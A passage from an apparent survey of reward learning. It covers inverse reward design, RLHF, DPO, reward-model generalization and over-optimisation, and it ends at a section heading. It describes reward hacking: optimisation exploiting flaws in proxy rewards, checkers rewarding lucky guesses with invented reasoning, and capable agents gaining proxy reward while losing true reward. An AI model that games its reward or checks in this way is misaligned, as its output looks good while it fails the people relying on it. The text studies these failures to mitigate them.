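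- They considered only linear rewards. If the robot saw terrain as red, green and blue values, there would probably be no weighted sum of the three that matched what the designer wanted.
- The inference has to solve a planning problem explicitly, which is slow in complex worlds.
- The model treats a designer's errors as independent accidents, but real designers may make the same kind of mistake repeatedly.

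### Asking the designer

A robot that can't tell lava from gold could ask. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a woman setting up an assistant to buy flights. She likes low prices but would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her first reward function counts only price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, the assistant picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she thinks she has finished. Because the assistant never wrongly picked an overnight flight, she forgets to penalise those, and it buys one next.

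Ordinary IRD would not have helped her. Her final reward function shows that she considers the $7 flight the best of that batch, but not how she would rank the others. In the active version, she chooses between two reward functions, one that would lead to a $6 overnight flight and one that would lead to an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants, but her choice of the $8 flight shows that she dislikes flying overnight. Comparisons like this can provide much more information. A perfectly reliable designer who picks the best of four reward functions can give only four possible answers, but if she compares them two at a time, she can reveal which of 24 possible rankings is hers.

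The system chooses the question it expects to be most informative. A good question has an answer that the system can't predict but the designer can give with confidence. She may have to pick from a short list of reward functions, or set the weight of one feature while the others stay fixed.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this on simulated flights with 20 features each, and on a grid of hot objects to approach and cold ones to avoid. The system asked up to 20 questions in one training environment and was then scored in 100 new ones. At first, it learned more from long lists of options. But after as few as five questions, short lists gave better results than full IRD, even when the system chose the options at random. Results were better still when it chose options for the information they would provide.

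In another test, the true reward depended on combinations of features. A system whose prior excluded such rewards and allowed only simple weighted sums became confident in its answer and performed badly, but a system that allowed for combinations could learn the true reward even though all its questions were about simple weighted sums.

These results probably overstate how well the method would work with real people, because the designers were simulated and chose according to the same formula, with the same β, that the system used to interpret them. Questions of this kind also can't fix the lava problem. If the training world has no lava, the designer sees the same behaviour whatever weight a reward gives lava, so the system can't learn that weight from her answers, as Mindermann and colleagues acknowledged.

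The designer has to see an environment with lava to learn that the reward should account for it. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He, 2021) describes a system that searches during development for environments where the current reward might produce bad behaviour, and shows them to the designer. In a simplified driving task, this improved the car's behaviour in new environments faster. The approach addresses the right problem, but it can only propose environments that its simulator can produce, so someone must already have thought to include lava.

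Other methods make the designer's job easier. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets her write a separate proxy for each training environment instead of one that works in all of them. It then uses IRD's model of the designer to combine these proxies into an estimate of the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trains a policy on a handwritten proxy. People compare that policy's behaviour with a reference policy's, and the system corrects the proxy only where its reward was too high.

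### Training against many possible rewards

IRD needs a model of the designer and a list of candidate rewards. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, do without both. They start from a reference policy, an existing way of doing the task, and assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of *r* over the situations this policy meets. Elsewhere the two may differ in any way at all. They then train a new policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward that fits this description. The problem reduces to maximising

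r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²)

P is the new policy's average proxy reward, on a scale where the reference policy averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. D measures how far the situations the new policy visits differ from those the reference policy visits, and it is never smaller than P². Suppose r = 0.6 and two policies both have P = 1. The one with D = 2 scores −0.2, and the one that stays closer to the reference policy, with D = 1.25, scores +0.2. If the assumption about r is correct and the second policy visits only situations that the reference policy also visits, its true reward is guaranteed to beat the reference policy's by at least 0.2.

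Liu and colleagues compared this "max-min" method with ORPO, an earlier method that trains on the proxy itself with a penalty for straying from the reference policy. The test tasks included simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-sugar management. In the traffic task, for example, the proxy rewards speed while the true reward depends on commuting time. Another task was chatbot training, where a small language model's scores were the proxy and a much larger model's scores were the true reward. On the scale below, the reference policy scores 0.

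| Task | True reward: ORPO | True reward: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Blood sugar | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Chatbot | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Max-min's scores in the worst-case columns are less impressive than they look, because it trains on exactly that measure. On the true reward, each method scored higher on two of the four tasks. That comparison slightly favored ORPO, because the researchers chose its settings using the true reward, which nobody can do in practice. The pandemic result is the most encouraging for max-min. ORPO scored below the reference policy, which is how the paper defines reward hacking, and max-min did not.

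Max-min's performance depends heavily on r, and nobody knows the right value in advance. In the traffic task, the reference policy's true reward was −1,004 on the original scale. Max-min improved this to about −750 with r = 0.3 and −733 with r = 0.4. With r at 0.1, at 0.2, or anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8, it did worse than the reference policy. Liu and colleagues picked r = 0.3 because it gave the best worst-case score. This rule doesn't require the true reward, and it worked in this case.

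They also tried a version that considers only rewards built from a known list of features. Its worst-case reward is a short list of weights, so a designer can see where the proxy is most vulnerable, which in the traffic task was the distance between vehicles. This version had the best worst-case score when the true reward used the listed features. When the true reward used features missing from the list, the lava problem returned, and this version's worst-case score fell from 0.20 to −0.12 in the traffic task and from 0.65 to −0.17 in the pandemic task.

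Another approach shrinks rewards that look unreliable. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains five separate estimates of each action's value and collects ratings from three simulated annotators. With the settings used in the experiments, the system divides an action's estimated value by 1 plus the disagreement among the estimates plus the disagreement among the annotators. An action with an estimated value of 4 and disagreements of 1 and 3 scores 0.8, so it ranks below an action with an estimated value of 2 and no disagreement.

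Singha tested this on grids where the goal is worth 10 points and "trap" cells give a misleading 4. On the largest grid, visits to traps fell from 4,289.5 to 274, a drop of 93.6%. On a smaller grid, Singha separated the effect of measuring uncertainty from that of acting on it. The ordinary learner hit the trap 16.2 times, and one that measured both kinds of disagreement but didn't discount its rewards still hit it 13.5 times. Discounting cut this to about zero. Similarly, in the example of the two routes, including the possibility that lava was terrible didn't change the choice of a robot that planned on the average.

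But the robot seems to have avoided the traps by leaving much of the task undone. On the largest grid, its average reward fell from 166 to 1.2. A robot that reached the goal on its last permitted step would still score 2 points, since reaching the goal adds 10 and 80 steps subtract 8, so the robot must have missed the goal in many runs. The test also favored the method, because Singha programmed one of the three annotators to give erratic ratings at the traps. If all three had misjudged the traps in the same way, their disagreement would have been zero.

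The same kind of caution can help language models. *Best-of-N* sampling improves answers by generating N of them and keeping the one that a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer, scores highest. When N is large, the highest-scoring answer often exploits a flaw in the reward model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) subtract a penalty for unfamiliar answers from the score. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers, and measure unfamiliarity by its prediction error. With 512 answers per question from a small Llama model, this raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 71.5% to 81.1%.

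They had trained the penalty on GSM8K problems. On BBH-Hard, a set of quite different reasoning tasks, it raised accuracy from 1.7% to 11.0%. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer did better, at 22.1%. The penalty helped there because typical answers were right more often than the ones the reward model scored highest. A correct but unusual answer would incur the same penalty as a bad one, just as a cautious robot in Lavaland would steer around the gold.

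## Learning a reward from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) infers a reward from people's choices between a system's outputs. It suits tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't easily demonstrate it or write a rule for it. For a chatbot, the process usually has four steps:

1. Developers take a language model that has learned to predict text and train it further on answers that people wrote. This produces the starting model.
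2. The starting model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one.
3. Developers train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score highly on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.

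### Fitting the reward model

Suppose a user asks what inflation is. Answer A is short and plain, answer B is long and technical, and the reward model scores them rA and rB. The *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952, turns the two scores into a prediction:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

This is the rule that described the diner's choices, with β fixed at 1. A gap of 1 again predicts that 73% of choices will favour A, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the rule to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

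The training loss measures how badly the model predicted the raters' choices:

loss = average of −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

If a rater picks A, the loss is 0.31 if the model gave that choice a 73% chance and 1.31 if it gave it a 27% chance. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss, which raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones.

Raters only compare answers to the same question, and the loss depends only on the difference between those answers' scores. The comparisons therefore can't establish whether a good answer about inflation is better than a poor one about gardening, but choosing between two answers about inflation doesn't require that information.

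### Training the chatbot, with or without a reward model

In the last step, the algorithm tries to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − λ × log(π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and π(y|x) and π₀(y|x) are the probabilities that the chatbot and the starting model give that answer. λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.1 and training has made an answer ten times as likely, the penalty is 0.23 points. Training too hard to raise a learned score can lower the true quality of the answers, so the penalty keeps the chatbot close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. It also discourages the chatbot from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

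Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) starts from a known formula for the policy that maximises the penalised reward:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ λ) ÷ Z(x)

If the starting model is equally likely to give A or B, and A scores one point more, the best policy with λ = 1 gives A 2.7 times as often as B. With λ = 0.5 it gives A 7.4 times as often. Z(x) plays the same role as Z in inverse reward design, and computing it would mean summing over every possible answer. But the formula also works in reverse, giving the reward that would make a particular policy the best one:

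r(x, y) = λ × log(π*(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x)) + λ × log Z(x)

Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers and cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−λ × (LA − LB)))

where LA is the logarithm of how many times likelier A is under the chatbot than under the starting model, and LB is the same for B. Both are easy to compute, so developers can train the chatbot directly on the raters' choices, using the same loss as before. Each comparison makes the chosen answer likelier relative to the rejected one, and the adjustment is larger when the chatbot's implied rewards rank the two wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

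In their tests, on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat standard RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that DPO still penalises drift implicitly, because its formula includes the starting model. DPO also keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, so it loses the same information about raters as RLHF.

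### Disagreement and strength of feeling

Suppose 60% of raters mildly prefer the plain answer about inflation, and the other 40%, who need the detail, strongly prefer the technical one. Each choice counts once, however strong the preference. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the split, so the model learns to score the plain answer higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. If the plain answer is worth 1 point more than the technical one to each person in the majority and 10 points less to each person in the minority, its average advantage is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4. The reward model therefore gives the higher score to the answer that is worse on average.

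The learned gap would also be 0.41 if the minority barely cared, or if every rater was almost indifferent and picked the plain answer 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same result in all these cases because it treats disagreement as noise around a single shared reward.

The figure of −3.4 depends on the contentious assumption that one person's points are comparable with another's. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cites theorems from social choice theory, the mathematical study of group decisions, showing that no method of combining preferences can meet every fairness criterion at once. Lambert adds that a single score must compress many different qualities, and that people's preferences shift over time, even while they label a long series of examples.

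Scores would record how strongly raters feel, but Christiano and colleagues found that people's comparisons were much more consistent than their scores. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) cites two earlier studies of language systems that found numerical scores more useful than comparisons. The better choice probably depends on the task.

### From a backflip to InstructGPT

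Researchers had been learning rewards from comparisons for years, mostly on small problems. Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, scaled the method up to neural networks that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. Contractors with no special expertise watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds to choose the better one. Meanwhile, the agent continued training and the system kept refitting its reward model. Because people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious, the researchers assumed that 10% of answers were random.

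On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true reward. Results were mixed on the seven Atari games, which used 5,500 human comparisons each. The agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because the short clips were hard to judge. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than a similar agent trained on the game's own score, because raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking another car.

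In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made in under an hour. It isn't clear how to write a reward function for a backflip, but people can recognize one. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. The team estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, not much more than the $25 of computing needed to train an Atari agent.

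"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" included a test in which all the comparisons were collected at the start of training. The learned reward then captured only part of the task. One agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. In the main experiments, people made new comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed, which avoided this problem.

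OpenAI later used RLHF to make language models write better summaries, and then to make GPT-3 follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the instruction-following models, called InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and ranked sets of four to nine model outputs. Ranking nine outputs yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The team used about 13,000 prompts for the written answers, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

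Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the user's text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

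The chatbot also picked up the raters' habits. It was asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, and it listed unpredictable factors and several possible outcomes, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain claims. They also told raters to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

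The raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. This disagreement limits how accurate any reward model can be. Even one that always predicted the majority view would match a single rater only 73% to 84% of the time. The lower figure applies if disagreement is concentrated in evenly split comparisons, and the higher one if it is spread equally across all of them. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy. Most comparisons were judged by only one rater, so the data rarely showed which ones people disagreed on.

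Kirk and colleagues surveyed 95 papers on human feedback and found the same neglect of disagreement. Many treated preferences as stable and universal. Almost all of the papers that trained large language models recruited crowdworkers, and at least 13 also relied on their own authors for tasks such as writing starter prompts or evaluating the results.

### Feedback from AI models

Developers now get many of their comparisons from AI models that apply written principles. This builds on *constitutional AI*, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. TDWI (2026) describes two phases. In the first, a model writes an answer, criticises it against the principles and revises it, and developers train the model on the revised answers. In the second, the model writes pairs of answers, and another model judges which answer in each pair follows the principles better. Reinforcement learning then proceeds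 much as it would with human raters.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the principles and values Anthropic intends its Claude models to follow, and how it intends them to behave. *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (InfoQ, 2026) and *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) report that Anthropic uses the document to produce synthetic training data and rank responses. Earlier versions listed standalone rules, while this one explains the reasons for its principles, which Anthropic hopes will help Claude apply them to new situations. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals".

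AI feedback shifts much of the human judgement from comparing individual answers to writing the principles. This can help with questions like the one about inflation. A principle that explanations should suit the reader would direct the judging model to consider who is asking, which a 60:40 vote doesn't capture. AI feedback also lets developers collect far more comparisons than people could make. But the few people who write the principles now settle questions that a large group of raters would have disagreed about, and the judging model still has to apply the principles correctly.

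### Predicting judgements outside the training data

A reward model will score many answers that no rater has seen, and serve users whose tastes differ from the raters'. InstructGPT provides some encouraging evidence that reward models can generalize to new raters. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for the raters used in training and only slightly lower, 69.6%, for the new raters. However, the new raters had followed the same instructions and judged the same kinds of prompt as the others.

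*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adjust when users want different things. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, length, technical detail, objectivity and organisation. They then wrote four versions of the prompt, each intended to make a different answer the best one. For a question about armed robbery, one version asked for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers. Each version also had two paraphrases, to check whether rewording changed the ranking.

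The 24 reward models had between 7 and 685 billion parameters. Some were networks trained to output a score, some were general language models asked to judge answers, and some were chatbots trained with DPO, which implicitly assign a reward to each answer.

| | Best answer of four | Better answer of two | Same ranking for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 50% | – |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters, outputs a score) | 49.16% | 69.97% | 57.95% |
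| Qwen3 (235 billion parameters, ranks the answers) | 49.27% | 69.77% | 16.34% |
| Tulu 3 (8 billion parameters, trained with DPO) | 31.07% | 55.38% | 58.76% |

The best model therefore picked the right answer just under half the time, even though each prompt indicated what kind of answer the user wanted. Qwen3's unstable rankings also suggest a problem for AI feedback, since a judge that changes its ranking when someone rewords a request will produce inconsistent training data. But keeping all four answers in the same order is a demanding test, and Qwen3 was not specially trained as a judge.

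Some of the errors may lie in the benchmark. Language models wrote the prompts and answers, so their output determined which answer counted as "right". Two other models screened the results, a third settled disagreements, and the researchers checked a random 20% by hand. The test is also limited to English and to differences of style, so a model that can't match a user's preferred level of formality may still recognise dangerous advice. Zhou and Li did not test whether a better score on RMGAP leads to a better chatbot.

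Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested whether reward models transfer between datasets, using three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They also studied what happens when the supervisor is weaker than the system it supervises, as people may be with very capable AI. They trained a small "teacher" on half of a dataset's original labels, had it label the other half, and trained a larger "student" on the teacher's labels. They tested the student on its own dataset and on the other two in the same category.

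The table gives the percentage of pairs that Llama models judged correctly. The models in every row but the last learned from HelpSteer3, one of the helpfulness datasets.

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| Student, teacher's labels | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Student, teacher's labels, with anchoring | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
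| Large model, original labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Large model, original labels from the dataset tested | 79.3 | 72.6 | 77.3 |

The ordinary student did fairly well on its own dataset but barely better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful. The weak teacher was only part of the problem. Averaged over all the transfers, ordinary students scored 6.4 points below a large model trained on the dataset tested. Large models trained on their own dataset's original labels, rather than a weak teacher's, still scored 5.2 points below it.

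Le and colleagues proposed the "anchoring" in the table as a remedy. It penalises the student when its internal activity moves too far from that of the original language model, which may preserve general knowledge that narrow training would overwrite. Anchoring reduced the average shortfall to 5.5 points, removing most of the part caused by the weak teacher. It didn't always help. An anchored Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below its teacher's 59.4%.

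The datasets share the label "helpful" but differ in many ways. Preferred answers average 389 tokens (words or parts of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. UltraFeedback's preferences come from evaluations based on GPT-4, while Anthropic Helpful records human comparisons. Some of the lost accuracy may reflect different standards rather than poor learning. If two groups of raters would disagree about the same pair of answers, a reward model that gives each answer a single score can't match both groups. Le and colleagues changed the prompts, answers and standards together, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributed. Whatever the cause, high accuracy on held-out examples from one dataset is weak evidence that a reward model will work elsewhere.

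### Adapting to individual users

A reward model doesn't have to average people's judgements if its input specifies whose judgement to predict. Ouyang and colleagues suggested training models that developers could condition on the preferences of particular groups. For the question about inflation, such a model could favour the plain answer for general readers and the technical one for specialists. This works when the groups are known in advance, but a new user may not fit any of them.

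In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) designed a system to adapt to new people from a few examples. It takes a person's earlier choices and a new pair of options, and predicts the next choice without retraining. They proved that a simplified version of the network will get some new people's choice probabilities wrong, however many choices it sees. This is because choice frequencies level off as preferences get stronger. Doubling the reward gap from 2 to 4 raises the predicted share of choices for the better option only from 88% to 98%. The simplified network applies one fixed linear conversion to everyone's choices, which can't undo this curve.

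Sun and colleagues call this a fundamental limit of yes-or-no choices, but their proof is narrower. Under the Bradley–Terry model they assume, enough choices by one person reveal the size of the gap, and a network that could undo the curve would recover it. In practice, people rarely make enough similar choices, so information about the strength of each preference would still be valuable.

They proposed getting it from response times. In a standard psychological model, people accumulate evidence until it reaches a threshold, so they decide faster when they have a stronger preference. With suitable units, this gives

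reward gap = average choice ÷ (2 × average response time)

where a choice counts as +1 for one option and −1 for the other. If someone's choices average 0.46 and their response times average 0.23, the gap is 1.

Response times raised the accuracy of a small language model, GPT-2, from 69.4% to 87.5% on simulated people unlike those in the training data. For people like those in the training data, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 90.5%. The team also used records of 42 real people choosing between pairs of foods. With 16 earlier choices to learn from, accuracy on unfamiliar people rose from 63.1% to 70.5%.

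Choosing a snack is much simpler than comparing two long chatbot answers, where response time also depends on how much there is to read. Christiano and colleagues similarly found that, for all but the shortest video clips, the time people took to judge was roughly proportional to the clip's length. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to measure reliably in practice and suggest looking for other signals of preference strength.

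Adapting to each user also doesn't settle what to do when an answer affects someone else. Ouyang and colleagues warned that models fitted to one group's preferences could still affect wider society. For example, a user may be very happy with a chatbot's help in writing a cruel post about a coworker, but the comparisons don't include the coworker's preferences.

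## What happens when a learned reward is optimised hard

Training searches for the answers that the reward model scores highest, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. A reward model that is accurate on almost every answer can therefore still steer training towards bad ones. *Over-optimisation* means optimising a proxy reward, such as the reward model's score, so far that the true reward stops rising or starts to fall.

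Suppose the true quality of a chatbot's answers follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A reward model scores 999 of every 1,000 answers perfectly and overrates the other by 20 points, whatever its quality, so its average error is only 0.02 points. A developer then uses best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers.

| n | Chance that an overrated answer wins | Average quality of the winner | Average quality with a perfect reward model |
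|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 1.5 | 3.9 |

With up to 100 answers, the flaw hardly matters. With 1,000, an overrated answer usually wins, and its quality is often no better than average. With 10,000, each batch contains about ten overrated answers, and quality recovers slightly because the best of them wins.

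### Ordinary errors and extreme ones

Small, frequent errors do less damage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out what happens when the score is the true quality plus an independent error and both follow bell curves:

expected gain in quality = gain in score × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

If quality and error have equal variance, half of the gain in score is real. The best of 16 answers then scores about 2.5 points above average, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error. Even so, quality keeps rising however large n gets.

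That reassurance fails if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve falls. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) considered errors that are independent of quality and much more prone to extremes than quality is. They proved that if a system accepts only answers scoring above a threshold, the average quality of the accepted answers falls back to where it started as the threshold keeps rising. In the table, quality recovered a little because every error was the same size. With heavy tails, larger errors are always possible, so the search keeps selecting for them instead of for quality. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

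Errors whose size depends on an answer's quality can also cause trouble, even without heavy tails. Suppose a reward model scores excellent and terrible answers perfectly but is very noisy about middling ones. A middling answer will occasionally score far above the excellent ones, so extremely high scores will nearly always belong to middling answers, even though the model's errors average zero at every level of quality.

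### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to measure over-optimisation, but collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used most of those labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the chatbot's answers.

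They also needed a measure of how far optimisation had moved the chatbot. The drift penalty in RLHF already uses the logarithm of how many times likelier an answer has become. Averaged over the new system's answers, this logarithm is the *KL divergence* from the starting model. For best-of-n there is a simple formula. Rank every possible answer from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Best-of-n makes an answer at rank u about n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before, and averaging the logarithm gives

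KL = ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n

This is about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper limit on the true KL. If a model has two equally likely answers, the true KL never exceeds 0.69, however large n is. The formula is close when the same answer is unlikely to come up twice among the n samples, as with long pieces of text.

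Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted the gold score:

- Best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)
- Reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α (how fast the gold score rises at first) and β (how strongly it bends downwards) differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, with a gold score of 1.25. By 60,000 answers, the score has fallen to 1.16. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

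Larger proxies gave higher peaks and gentler declines. More data helped too, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were little better than guessing. Reinforcement learning moved the chatbot much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so a given KL doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives limits for several alternative measures. Taking the average over the starting model's answers instead, for example, raises the limit for n = 16 from 1.8 to 12.2.

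Independent, bell-shaped errors can't explain why the gold score eventually fell. Gao and colleagues mainly attributed the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, a proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Kwa and colleagues reached a similar view after testing two open reward models. They found the models' scores broadly consistent with light tails, so they suspected that the errors depended on quality. They couldn't rule out that OpenAI's models had heavier tails.

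The gold model also made the problem easier than it is in practice. It gave consistent labels, and because it was the same kind of network as the proxies, they may have had more in common with it than with people. The experiment measured only how far the proxies departed from the gold model, so it left out any gap between the gold model and what people want.

### What later experiments added

Methods such as DPO, which don't use a separate reward model, show the same rise and fall, according to earlier work cited in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). Automatic checkers also miss some flaws. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a checker that looks only at the final answer to a maths problem gives the same reward for a valid derivation and for a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

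The evidence is mixed on whether larger systems over-optimise more. Gao and colleagues compared chatbots with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a study of DPO-like methods in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one. It also cites experiments with handwritten rewards in which more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones. These studies varied different things, so they don't establish a general trend.

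Gao and colleagues had found no neat formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad and colleagues derived one, in which the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the furthest the developer lets the system move. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and in their model the data reveals nothing about the rest. The best that training can do is therefore to find the best of those 2M, and the maximum of many bell-curve draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. The square root of K comes from a separate limit: if quality has a standard deviation of σ, a policy with a budget of K can't raise its average by more than σ√(2K).

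The test of the formula used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The curve fitted well, with an R² of 0.95 to 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit). For the smallest proxies, a curve using ln M without the square root fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is less certain than the sharply diminishing returns. Under the formula, if K is large enough not to matter, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

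### Proxies that can't be hacked

These experiments show how particular proxies fail. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy exists that cannot fail. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, improving the proxy reward can never reduce the true reward.

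Consider a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot's only options for each room are to clean it or not.

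The second proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 1 true point and no proxy points. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns an average of half a true point and half a proxy point. The worse policy therefore scores higher on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If a robot can vary the probabilities of its actions freely, even within a small range, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or treat them all as equal. A policy's expected reward is a sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. If two sets of weights point in even slightly different directions, some small change in behaviour will raise one sum and lower the other. Restricting the robot to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy doesn't help, because such changes are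 still possible within that set.

Useful unhackable proxies exist when the list of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added a small missing condition to the proof and extended the theory to agents that plan using a learned model of their surroundings. Errors in that model, like errors in a proxy reward, can reverse the ranking of two policies, and even a finite list of policies does not guarantee a useful model that avoids this.

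Hackability is a weak criticism of a proxy, though, because one misranked pair of policies is enough, however obscure the policies or small the disagreement. The definition even counts cases where the proxy undervalues a very good outcome. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The theorem rules out a proof of safety based on the proxy alone, but doesn't show how much harm optimisation will do.

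### When optimisation becomes catastrophic

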